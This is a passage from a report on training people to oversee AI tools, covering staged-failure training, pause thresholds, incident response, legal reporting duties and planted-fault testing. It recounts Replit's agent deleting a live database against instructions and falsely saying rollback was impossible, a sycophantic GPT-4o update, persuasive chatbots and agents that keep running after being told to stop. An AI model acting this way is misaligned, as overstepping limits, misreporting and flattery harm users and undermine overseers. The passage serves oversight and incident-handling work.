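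Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or book a featured hotel. The role-players' odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the video group's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). If half of the video group had given in, for example, about 37% of the role-players would have.

A short course can therefore change what people do, not only what they say about themselves. It is less clear that it improved their judgement. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which suggests that the training partly made people more reluctant to agree to any chatbot's request. However, among people who did pay, role-players gave more than the video group to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These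 figures leave out everyone who refused, so they are weak evidence that the training helped people tell the two requests apart.

Resisting a sales pitch is also a different skill from noticing that a diagnosis or code is wrong. Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the training, and the result barely reached statistical significance.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the right skill but had no untrained comparison group. The researchers gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a case to diagnose before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy rose in 65 students and fell in 26. Students in both groups said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy stayed the same said it had. They could evidently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change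 was for the better. In practice, they would need someone to tell them the right answer, which a trainer can do but often nobody can in ordinary work.

### When distrust costs more than it saves

A course that makes people suspicious of everything would help them catch more faults but could also do harm. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians who could consult a language model scored 27.5 percentage points higher than colleagues who used conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Physicians who refuse to use a model that good give up a large benefit, and even those who did use it seem to have missed part of that benefit.

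An invented example shows how training can help people catch more failures but make their decisions worse overall. Suppose an AI tool gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a doctor who rejects an answer and works alone is right 75% of the time. Before a course, the doctor rejects 40% of the wrong answers and 2% of the sound ones. Afterwards, the doctor rejects 60% and 8%. The doctor now catches ten more wrong answers and corrects seven or eight of them, but also rejects 57 more sound answers and gets about 14 of those wrong. Patients are worse off, with about seven more wrong answers overall, although the hit rate has risen by half. The doctor's sensitivity (d′) also falls slightly, from about 1.8 to 1.7.

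The AutoCAMS experiments show little sign of such harm. People who had experienced an earlier failure checked more but didn't take detectably longer. However, neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate, so they can't rule it out. Fan and colleagues found that trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the role-play and after the history video, which also covered the limits of AI. Evidently a course needn't be sophisticated to lower trust, and lower trust isn't a good measure of whether a course has worked.

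### How long the effect lasts

Reichenbach and colleagues followed people for about two hours. Trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the extra checking continued to the end of the session. An employer whose staff survey shows that trust has recovered therefore can't assume that people have stopped checking. People can also say they distrust a tool and still accept its output without checking it.

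Two hours in a laboratory is very short, since Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects develop over months and years in real jobs. The effect of a failure looked much more fragile in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where it seemed to disappear after one correct task, but that experiment had very few participants.

The difference may be partly due to what people saw. AutoCAMS participants saw a wrong diagnosis, were later tested on another, and had already learned which readings to check. The coding participants saw an automatic check fail, which is no reason to doubt code that passes it, and they had no set procedure to use. If this explanation is right, a staged failure works best as a reason to keep using a method people already know. A trial could test this guess by varying both the kind of failure people see and whether they have already learned a checking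 procedure.

None of these results supports a particular interval between refresher courses. Field trials of security training come closer to the time scale employers need.

### Rules for designing a course

The AutoCAMS results support the first three rules below fairly directly, at least for tools that resemble the simulation. The others are reasonable inferences, but nobody tested them as training methods in these experiments.

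1. Teach people how to check an output before showing them a failure. Someone who learns that a tool can be wrong, but not how to find out when, can only worry about it.
2. Stage a failure of each function that people will rely on. For a diagnostic tool, that means at least one missed problem and one false finding. For a coding agent, add a false report and an action outside its permissions.
3. Let trainees meet the failure while they are working, after the tool has been right several times, and tell them the answer soon afterwards. A slide about the same failure is only a warning, and everyone in the AutoCAMS experiments had a warning.
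4. Ask trainees to write down their own answer, or what they expect a reading to show, before they look. The trainer can then see whether they noticed a conflict, and trainees can see whether the AI improved their answer or spoiled it.
5. Mix in plenty of sound outputs and count false alarms. Praise people for accepting good advice as well as for rejecting bad advice.
6. If the tool displays confidence scores or traffic lights, include a case where they are wrong.
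7. Test people again after a month and after three months, on new cases, and base the refresher dates on the results.

A hospital introducing a tool that marks brain bleeds could do most of this in half a day. It might use 40 old scans with known diagnoses, including six where the tool had missed a bleed and another six where it had marked a healthy region. With only six missed bleeds, a single scan would change the share a radiologist catches by about 17 percentage points, which is too coarse for deciding who may work with the tool. With 20 radiologists, the hospital would have 120 judgements on missed bleeds and 120 on false marks, enough to see whether the group is much weaker on one than the other and to adjust the next course.

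## How to respond and escalate

In a training session, a radiologist who catches a false mark only has to write down the answer, but on a real ward they have to decide whether to keep using the tool, whom to call, and what to do about the patients whose scans it read that morning. A sensible order is to pause or limit the system, protect people and data, preserve the record, check the facts against sources outside the system, report the problem, and decide whether to restart it. In a serious case, someone should call the responder as soon as the system has stopped, while others continue with the next steps.

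### Pausing or limiting the system

The person who notices the problem should act first, as far as their access allows. A user can end a session, an operator can pause an agent, and a responder can halt the system for everyone. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also lists alternatives to a full stop, including disabling an agent's tools, returning to an earlier model, limiting the number of requests and adding human approval. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises stopping ongoing harm first and choosing measures that staff can reverse. Its measures for agents include revoking the passwords and keys that connect them to other services.

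People can believe that an agent has stopped when it hasn't. Closing the browser window may leave it running on a server, and a scheduled job may start it again later. Typing "stop" into the chat only asks the agent to stop, whereas revoking its access limits what it can do even if it carries on. Trainees should use the real stop control on a test copy, then confirm that nothing is still running without relying on the agent's own report.

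### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a pause costs C, an unstopped fault costs H, and p is the probability that the warning sign means a real fault. Pausing costs C either way. Carrying on costs nothing if there is no fault and H if there is one, which averages out at p × H. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

p > C/H

If a pause costs $2,000 and an unstopped fault costs $200,000, the threshold for pausing is a 1% chance of a fault. An operator who pauses 100 times spends $200,000, as much as one fault would cost. If two of those 100 alarms are real, the operator has saved the company $200,000 overall despite being wrong 98 times. An operator who waits until a fault seems more likely than not is using a threshold of 50%. At a 30% chance of a fault, that operator would risk an average loss of $60,000 to save $2,000.

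The rule assumes that a pause prevents all of the harm. If an agent has already done half of the harm, a pause can save only $100,000, so the threshold doubles to 2%.

It can also mislead badly when pausing is dangerous. An operator who cuts off the controller of a chemical reactor's cooling system may cause the accident they feared. The damage from that accident belongs in C, and if C is larger than H, a plain stop isn't justified at any probability. The operator needs a third option, such as handing control to a trained person or a simpler automatic system.

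For example, a radiologist might suspect that an AI tool meant to move scans with likely brain bleeds to the top of the list is leaving some at the bottom. Switching the tool off for a shift would delay every patient whose bleed it ranks correctly, which the hospital estimates would cost $50,000. If the harm from a fault (H) is $200,000, switching the tool off is better than doing nothing when the chance of a fault is above 25%. A doctor could instead look quickly through the low-ranked scans, which would cost $1,000 and prevent half of the harm. This check is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1%, and switching the tool off is better only above 49%. Between those two figures, the hospital should keep the tool running and have a doctor check the low-ranked scans.

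The rule treats each pause separately, so it does not account for a backlog of alarms. If 40 alarms a day each need an hour of investigation and two engineers have 16 hours between them, 24 alarms are still waiting at the end of the day. The paused systems stay off for longer, which raises C, and a real fault may be among the unopened alarms. The engineers should start with the alarms where p × H is largest, and the team needs a quick check that clears most of the rest.

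The calculation is least useful for the worst faults. If H is $20 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and nobody can tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.1% chance by reading a log. It is better to do the calculation beforehand and give operators a short list of actions that always justify a stop, such as deleting data without permission.

### Protecting people and data

Pausing an AI system does not correct outputs that people have already used. If a tool has recommended wrong doses since Monday, switching it off on Wednesday leaves the patients from those two days at risk. The operator should work out who may be affected, and the responder should make sure someone contacts them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests using the logs to establish which users and sessions were involved, which records the system accessed and what actions it took.

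If an agent damages a database, a nightly backup can overwrite the last good copy with the damaged one, so whoever runs the backups should suspend that job or set the good copy aside. If an agent may have exposed a password, changing the password matters more than finding out why the agent behaved as it did.

Staff also have to be able to do the work without the tool. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends standard fallback modes, but a fallback that is written down and never practised may fail because skills fade without use. Training should include part of a shift with the tool off and an exercise in which trainees have half an hour to read a log and list the people to call.

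### Preserving logs and prompts

The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, says organisations should keep at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls and document searches, along with the identity of the person or system behind each interaction. The Coalition for Secure AI adds the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the model version and its settings. Its guide notes that a model may give different outputs for the same input, so running the request again can't replace the original record.

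Staff should stop the system, copy the record and only then clean up. The two incident guides seem to disagree on the order, with the Coalition for Secure AI wanting forensic copies before containment and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre putting stopping ongoing harm first. Treating stopping and cleaning as separate steps resolves most of this conflict, because revoking an agent's access usually destroys nothing. But the coalition's containment measures for assistants with memory include resetting that memory and purging the conversation history, which would erase the evidence. If the agent is deleting customer files, staff should stop it even if that loses some evidence.

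The operator normally makes the copy, although a user may hold the only record of a conversation. Prompts often contain personal data, and the Cloud Security Alliance advises treating logs as sensitive archives, so nobody should paste a patient's conversation into the team chat. Investigators who use an AI tool to read the logs should run it in an isolated environment, because the logs may contain an attacker's instructions. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers who control a high-risk system's automatically generated logs to keep them for at least six months.

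A good exercise is for one trainee to save the record of an incident and another, who did not see it, to reconstruct the events from that record. This quickly reveals any missing times, prompts or versions.

### Checking facts outside the system

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a database despite his instruction not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin then asked about restoring it. In a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database, but that this was wrong and "the rollback did work".

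Lemkin could have checked the claim without the agent. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, but it also says that Lemkin could not roll back the changes. Fortune (2025) says that he recovered the data manually, which doesn't quite match his own post, but in both accounts he got it back.

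The false claim could have done more damage than the deletion, because someone who believes the data is gone may build a new database over the old one or delete the damaged project, destroying data that was still recoverable. Asking the same agent to repair the database would also give it another chance to change the data.

The operator should make this check with whoever runs the backups or with the vendor's support staff. In training, an agent could report that no backup exists, and trainees would have to check whether that is true without asking the agent again. They should also practise with an agent that reports it has restored everything, by comparing the number of records with the last export and opening a few records they know.

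Masad announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases probably protects customers more than any training course, because an agent can't delete a live database it can't reach.

### Reporting by an agreed route

A first report should state what the person saw and when, what they have stopped, what is still running, and where the record is. It doesn't need a diagnosis, and waiting for one may delay the report by an hour.

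Severity levels determine how fast people should act and whom they should call. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends judging severity by how far the problem could spread, its effect on patients or customers, and the legal exposure. The levels below are for an imaginary company, and a real one would need to set its own response times.

| Level | Example | What anyone may do at once | Who takes over, and when |
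|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chat assistant cites a source that doesn't exist | Reject the output | The team lead, at a weekly review |
| 2 | A coding agent edits files outside its task, with no effect on customers | Pause the agent | The operator on duty, within an hour |
| 3 | An agent deletes customer records or sends them elsewhere | Pause the agent and revoke its access | The responder on duty, within 15 minutes |
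| 4 | A fault could injure someone | Switch to the rehearsed fallback and warn the people at risk | The responder and the clinical or plant lead, immediately |

The level should reflect how serious the problem would be if the suspicion were right. A nurse who is only 10% sure that a tool is recommending dangerous doses should report a level 4 problem and say that she is unsure. If people lower the level because they have doubts, the most serious suspicions will be reported as minor. Anyone unsure which of two levels to choose should pick the higher one, and the responder can lower it later.

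Each level needs a named person and a deputy, not just a team name, so that reporters know whom to call. The time limit for a reply should run from when someone first noticed the problem. If the responder hasn't replied by then, the reporter should call the deputy, and having a fixed limit means they don't have to worry about seeming rude. Training should include a call that nobody answers, so that reporters practise going to the deputy.

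The company should give operators written permission to pause a system for, say, an hour without asking anyone, unless a sudden stop would be dangerous. Only the responder should be allowed to extend the pause or shut the system down for everyone. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, legal staff advise and communications staff are told. That seems right for a shutdown that affects every customer, but an operator who thinks those rules also apply to a two-minute pause may delay it to get legal advice.

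### Why warnings fail

A clear escalation route won't help if people don't use it or if those who receive a warning disregard it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of a warning that reached the company's decision-makers.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy before release. The company considered holding the update back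 because of the testers' impressions, but released it because users had responded well.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT‑4o. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even a few days mattered because 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

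OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and the user trial over the testers. The user trial was especially weak evidence that the update wasn't too flattering, because people often like being agreed with and would probably have liked the update whether it was more helpful or merely more flattering. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it had used such feedback to train the update.

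The decision was less obviously wrong at the time than it looks now. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't estimate how likely their warning was to be right. But delaying a routine update by a few days must have mattered little compared with the possible harm, so even a small chance that the testers were right would probably have justified a pause.

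The testers did speak up, which is as far as most training goes, but they lacked a way to turn an impression into evidence. They could have sent the same 50 messages to the old and new versions, including some from users who were mistaken or about to do something rash. Someone who didn't know which version had written each answer could then have marked the ones that simply agreed, so that the totals for the two versions could be compared. This might take a day, and a finding like "it agrees with bad plans twice as often" is much harder to overrule than "it feels off". OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems on qualitative evidence alone, even when the metrics look good.

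OpenAI deferred to numbers, but people also defer to senior colleagues. A junior doctor may keep quiet about an AI tool's wrong dose because the consultant has already accepted it. Trainers can prepare staff for this by having the most senior person in an exercise be confidently wrong and asking the most junior person to stop the system.

Operators have good reason to fear raising a false alarm. The company would pay the $200,000 for an unstopped fault, while an operator who pauses a system for nothing has to explain the missed deadline. To the operator, C may therefore seem large and H small, so the pause rule gives the wrong answer. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends blame-free reviews after incidents, and employers should not blame staff for reasonable false alarms either. Managers who tell staff to pause at 1% should expect mostly false alarms, and complaining about each one would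 teach staff to wait until they are more certain.

Unclear ownership also delays reports. When a hospital's AI tool misreads scans, the radiologists may think the IT department should handle it, while the IT department may think the vendor should. The Cloud Security Alliance advises deciding in advance whether responsibility lies with the security team, the application's team, the AI platform team or a formal combination of them. Trainees should be able to say who is responsible without looking it up.

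A fault that many people can see may go unreported because each assumes that somebody else has reported it. Suppose a lone witness would report a fault 80% of the time, but each of five witnesses would do so only 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five reports it is then 67%, lower than with a single witness. Employers should make clear that they want duplicate reports. Reports from different departments also help the responder see how far the problem has spread. In an exercise, a trainer could send the same faulty output separately to five people, tell each of them that the others have it, and count how many report it.

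### Deciding on a restart

Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. An operator can pause an agent without approval, but the responder should approve its return, ideally on the advice of someone whose deadline doesn't depend on the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends bringing a system back in stages, with criteria agreed in advance, management approval at important points and closer monitoring afterwards.

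The main danger after a repair is assuming that the fault is gone because it hasn't reappeared. A model's behaviour varies between runs, so one good run may be luck. If the fault appeared in one run out of five, an unrepaired system would pass a single test 80% of the time. It would take 14 good runs in a row to bring the chance of passing by luck below 5%. Staff should also check the agent's permissions, which they may have widened during the repair and forgotten to narrow again.

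Trainees should practise refusing to restart a system. The exercise could give the responder a manager who needs the system by noon, an engineer who is fairly sure it works, and one successful test.

### Reporting outside the organisation

Organisations must also report some incidents to the authorities, and the deadline may pass while staff are still investigating. The table covers the EU's AI Act and two American laws for developers of the most powerful models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

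| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployers of high-risk systems, after a serious incident | First the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 73 (from the same dates) | Providers of high-risk systems, after a serious incident | The national market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | Immediately after finding a likely causal link, and within 15 days at most. Within 10 days for a death, and 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
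| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, after a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days. Within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers, after a critical safety incident | New York's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours. Within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

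Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to health or the environment, even if the system causes the harm only indirectly (DLA Piper, 2025). A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's interests in several member states.

The copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* on a widely used reference site still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date of the reporting duty. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 doesn't change that article, but it postpones the rules that make a system high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the reporting duty the same later dates as Article 26. Systems already on the market before those dates mostly stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly,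 although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Providers may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so uncertainty about the cause does not excuse missing the deadline. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect the later search for causes. An engineer who fixes the model overnight and overwrites the faulty version could unintentionally break that rule. The Act measures the 15 days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital takes 12 days to tell its vendor, the vendor may therefore have only three days left to report, and it is safest to plan for that.

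For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a hospital's device vendor has to follow the medical device rules when patients are injured. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate timetable, which includes reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and submitting a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The 2026 postponement doesn't cover those models.

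In California, critical safety incidents include loss of control, theft or tampering involving a model, if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The firm says only large developers must report these incidents, but ZwillGen, another law firm, says all frontier developers must. The statute seems to support ZwillGen, because the text on Counsel Stack provides a reporting channel for "a frontier developer or a member of the public" and uses "large frontier developer" only for a separate duty to submit risk assessments. Users can therefore report incidents too. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

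New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that an incident can count even if nobody is injured. It is enough that a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Staff who test models at companies covered by the Act therefore need to recognise such behaviour for legal as well as technical reasons.

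On the published facts, neither the GPT-4o update nor the Replit deletion would clearly have qualified under any of these laws. Most operators and users will encounter older reporting rules first. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions the breach notification laws of all 50 American states and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), among others. The GDPR treats the loss of personal data as a breach and generally gives an organisation 72 hours after becoming aware of it to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If an operator sees an agent delete customer records at six on Friday evening and mentions it at nine on Monday morning, the company may have nine hours left to tell the regulator.

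## Testing training with drills, planted faults and field trials

A company can train its operators to report an AI agent that deletes a database on a Friday evening, but it won't know whether they would do so until there is a real deletion or a staged test.

### Four levels of evidence

Many trainers use the Kirkpatrick model to judge a course at four levels: what trainees thought of it, what they learned, how they behave at work afterwards, and what it did for the organisation. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares the model with practice at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and bags at American airports.

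| Level | What TSA did | Equivalent for people who supervise an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opinion | Surveyed trainees on a few key courses, aiming for 90% agreement with the survey's statements | A survey at the end of the course |
| 2. Knowledge | Set tests in selected courses | A quiz on the signs of abnormal behaviour |
| 3. Conduct | Followed up a few leadership courses | Whether they read the log and try the result in ordinary work |
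| 4. Results | Nothing yet | Whether fewer faults reach customers |

Watching what trainees do is a better test of training than asking them about it. GAO's example of a level 3 evaluation is a survey several months after the course, which depends on what trainees believe about themselves. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who had failed to resolve a silent fault were usually confident in the code.

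Completing a course doesn't always show that someone can apply what it taught. At nine of the ten airports GAO contacted, screeners learned some rule changes by reading a binder and signing it. Officers said this didn't ensure they knew how to apply the change at the checkpoint.

A full course may not do much better. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied staff at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre where everyone must take a yearly security course with videos and quizzes. The centre also sent them fake phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to steal passwords. Staff who had taken the course in the past month clicked on the fake links about as often as staff who were overdue for it. The odds of clicking fell by about 0.2% with each extra 30 days since the course.

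This comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit. Most of the staff had taken the course at some point, and if it had permanently improved everyone who took it, the date they took it would make no difference. But a permanent improvement seems unlikely, because earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review found that quiz scores rose after security training and fell back within four or five months, or within a month in one case.

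### Talking through an incident

In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through a staged incident. A facilitator reads out the first sign, such as a customer's complaint that an AI agent has sent her file to a stranger. The team members say what they would do and whom they would call. The facilitator then adds complications, such as the responder not answering or the vendor insisting that nothing is wrong. An observer writes down each decision and how long it took. Afterwards, the team compares these notes with the written plan and assigns someone to fix each gap.

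The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run two such exercises about AI with companies, other federal agencies and international partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises aimed to go beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents and find opportunities to share information. CISA says that in the first, which lasted four hours, more than 50 AI experts worked through an incident involving an AI-enabled system, including how their organisations would share information and work together.

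An exercise like this can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to warn customers. It is cheap and can simulate a disaster safely. But it doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed the fault, because the facilitator announces it. Fifty experts who have set aside the afternoon may also respond differently from one tired operator on a night shift. A company should therefore invite the people on the rota and have them make the calls, using the real phone list.

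CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) offers a useful model for evaluating an exercise, although Cyber Storm IX was about cloud security, not AI. CISA combined observations from the day of the exercise with questionnaires, evaluation meetings and problems that came up during its design. It found that organisations still had trouble linking their technical and business responses. Similarly, an engineer might halt an AI agent within a minute while the sales team keeps promising customers the agent's results.

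### Meeting failures in a simulator

Pilots and nuclear operators practise rare failures in simulators because staging them in a real aircraft or reactor would be dangerous. While the trainee does an ordinary task, the trainer triggers a failure without warning and records what the trainee does and when.

A driving experiment shows how to design such a session for silent failures. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), people supervised an automated car on a bend. At some point in each 15-second trial, the steering became slightly wrong and the car began to drift, with no alarm. The driver had to notice and take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In some trials, drivers also had to count certain letters they heard.

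The researchers needed to repeat failures to measure them precisely, but drivers would then have learned what to expect. The researchers therefore mixed six repetitions of four failures with 24 other failures that each appeared once and varied in timing and severity. A trainer can do the same with an AI agent, using a few standard faults to compare trainees and many others that no trainee has seen before.

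Mole and colleagues also argue that reaction time alone is a poor measure of safety. They recorded how many seconds were left, when the driver took over, before the car would have left the road. If a drifting car would leave the road after 4.7 seconds and the driver takes over after 1.5, 3.2 seconds are left. Drivers responded more slowly to milder failures, but that can still be safe. The equivalent measure for an AI agent is the time left before harm. An operator who takes eight minutes to stop an agent is fast enough if it would have deleted the first record after an hour, but too slow if it did so after five minutes.

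Every trial included some drift, though sometimes a negligible amount, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. In 2.5% of trials, drivers took over before anything had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded these trials. A trainer should count such early takeovers and include long stretches in which the agent behaves properly.

A copy of the company's system, with invented customers and no connection to the outside world, can serve as an inexpensive simulator for agents. The trainee should have other work to do during the exercise, because few operators spend the day watching a single agent. But people in a simulator know they are being tested, so an employer has to put faults into real work to find out what they do when they aren't expecting a test.

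### Planted faults at the airport

Airports have long planted faults to test their screeners. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener flags the bag or lets it through, and then learns that the threat was fictional. The system records the answer, and managers use each screener's hit rate, the share of planted threats they flag, to decide who needs more training. Many European airports bar screeners whose rate is too low from working until they have retrained and passed a test.

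Threat image projection shows screeners a gun in the X-ray image of a bag that contains none, so a miss harms nobody. It makes threats less rare, which should help because people tend to miss rare targets. It also gives screeners feedback, which real bags almost never provide. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) gives these reasons for expecting better detection, but the study measured how realistic the images looked, not whether screeners caught more real threats.

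Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the projected threats. To see how far this figure could be trusted, the researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. About 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems were much more common when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than when it added it to a bag (8%).

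If screeners caught all the unrealistic threats, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. That difference is fairly small, but it could be much larger for trays. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners might start looking for flaws in the image instead of for weapons.

The hit rate also leaves out false alarms, each of which typically leads to a manual search and a test for explosives, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. If managers rewarded only hits, false alarms would increase and queues would get longer.

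TSA also tests screeners covertly by having people try to carry forbidden items through the checkpoint. Local staff normally ran these tests, but in 2015 TSA also had a contractor run them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. TSA's early explanation was that local tests hadn't stayed secret. Officials at one small airport struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. TSA officials said the gap between local and contractor results narrowed after headquarters began discussing the results more often with airport directors.

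### How to plant faults in an AI system's work

Suppose a team of ten reviews 500 reports from coding agents each week, and about five contain a serious fault. Adding five planted faults a week would raise the share of faulty reports from 1% to about 2%, and each reviewer would see a planted fault about every two weeks. If the team added 50 instead, ten out of every eleven faults would be fake, and reviewers would soon assume that any fault they found was a drill. Bainbridge's warning that artificial failures destroy trust in the system applies most strongly at such high rates.

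The faults should vary in kind, difficulty and timing, because people who can predict them learn little beyond how to pass the test. If every planted false citation names a journal that doesn't exist, reviewers will learn to look up the journal and may stop checking whether real articles support the claim. They will catch more of the planted faults but miss the most common kind of false citation. Past incidents are a good source of faults because they are realistic. The TSA replaces threat images that nearly everyone catches with harder ones, and checks whether those that people often miss are unrealistically difficult. A team could review its own faults this way every few months.

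A planted case should differ from an ordinary one only in its fault. If planted reports always arrive at nine on Monday, or have a slightly different layout, trainees can recognise them without noticing the fault.

Staff should know that tests take place but not when. UC San Diego Health also assured its employees that their results would not affect their jobs. A few people, including the responder, have to know when a test is under way, or someone could report a planted data leak to the regulator. In a Swiss phishing trial described below, the company cancelled one fake email that imitated a fraudulent message from a chief executive, because it had caused too much confusion.

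Reviewers should find out that a fault was planted as soon as they have flagged or approved it, so that nobody acts on it. The lesson about what they missed can wait. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training, a lesson at a quieter time worked as well as one straight after the mistake. Reviewers who catch the planted fault must still check the rest of the output, because it may also contain a real fault.

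Software should remove the planted fault before it can do harm. The safest method is to alter a copy of the agent's report, keep the original, and hold the work until the reviewer has decided. If the reviewer approves the altered copy, the software blocks it and restores the original. At the end of each day, someone should check that the number of faults removed equals the number planted. They should also look for traces elsewhere, since a reviewer may already have pasted a false figure into an email. For systems whose actions take effect immediately, such as a drug pump or an agent connected to a live database, employers should plant faults only in a simulator.

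Somebody also has to check that the test is working. In 2013, nearly 14% of American airports reported no threat image projection results, partly because the software didn't work on their new X-ray machines. GAO later recorded that TSA had followed its recommendation to collect complete data. At UC San Diego Health, a Microsoft email filter quarantined nearly all the fake emails sent to one group in each of two months. In other months, Microsoft's software may have opened the links itself, which would have looked like an employee's mistake. Automatic checks on a coding agent's work could similarly remove a planted fault before any reviewer sees it.

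### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Faulty cases flagged, divided by all faulty cases | Someone who flags everything scores 100% |
| False-alarm rate | Sound cases flagged, divided by all sound cases | Cases that nobody has checked may not be sound |
| Time to notice | From the first visible sign to the person's first response | The average leaves out people who never noticed |
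| Time to report | From noticing to the responder receiving the report | A fast report may lack the facts the responder needs |
| Correct route | Reports that reached the right person by the agreed route, divided by all reports | A report to the right person may still get no answer |

The average time operators take to notice a fault can be misleading because it leaves out those who never notice. If five of ten operators notice a fault after two minutes and the other five never do, the average is two minutes, which sounds excellent. It is better to report the share who noticed within a limit set by the company, for example that half noticed within ten minutes.

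Hit rates from small tests are also very uncertain. If an operator catches 14 of 20 planted faults, the hit rate is 70%, but luck could have moved it a long way in either direction. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval. One good method for small numbers is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.7), n is the number of faults (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 0.668 ± 0.187, so the operator's true detection rate for such faults might be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If the operator then scored 17 out of 20 after a course, the interval would be about 64% to 95%, and the improvement could easily be luck.

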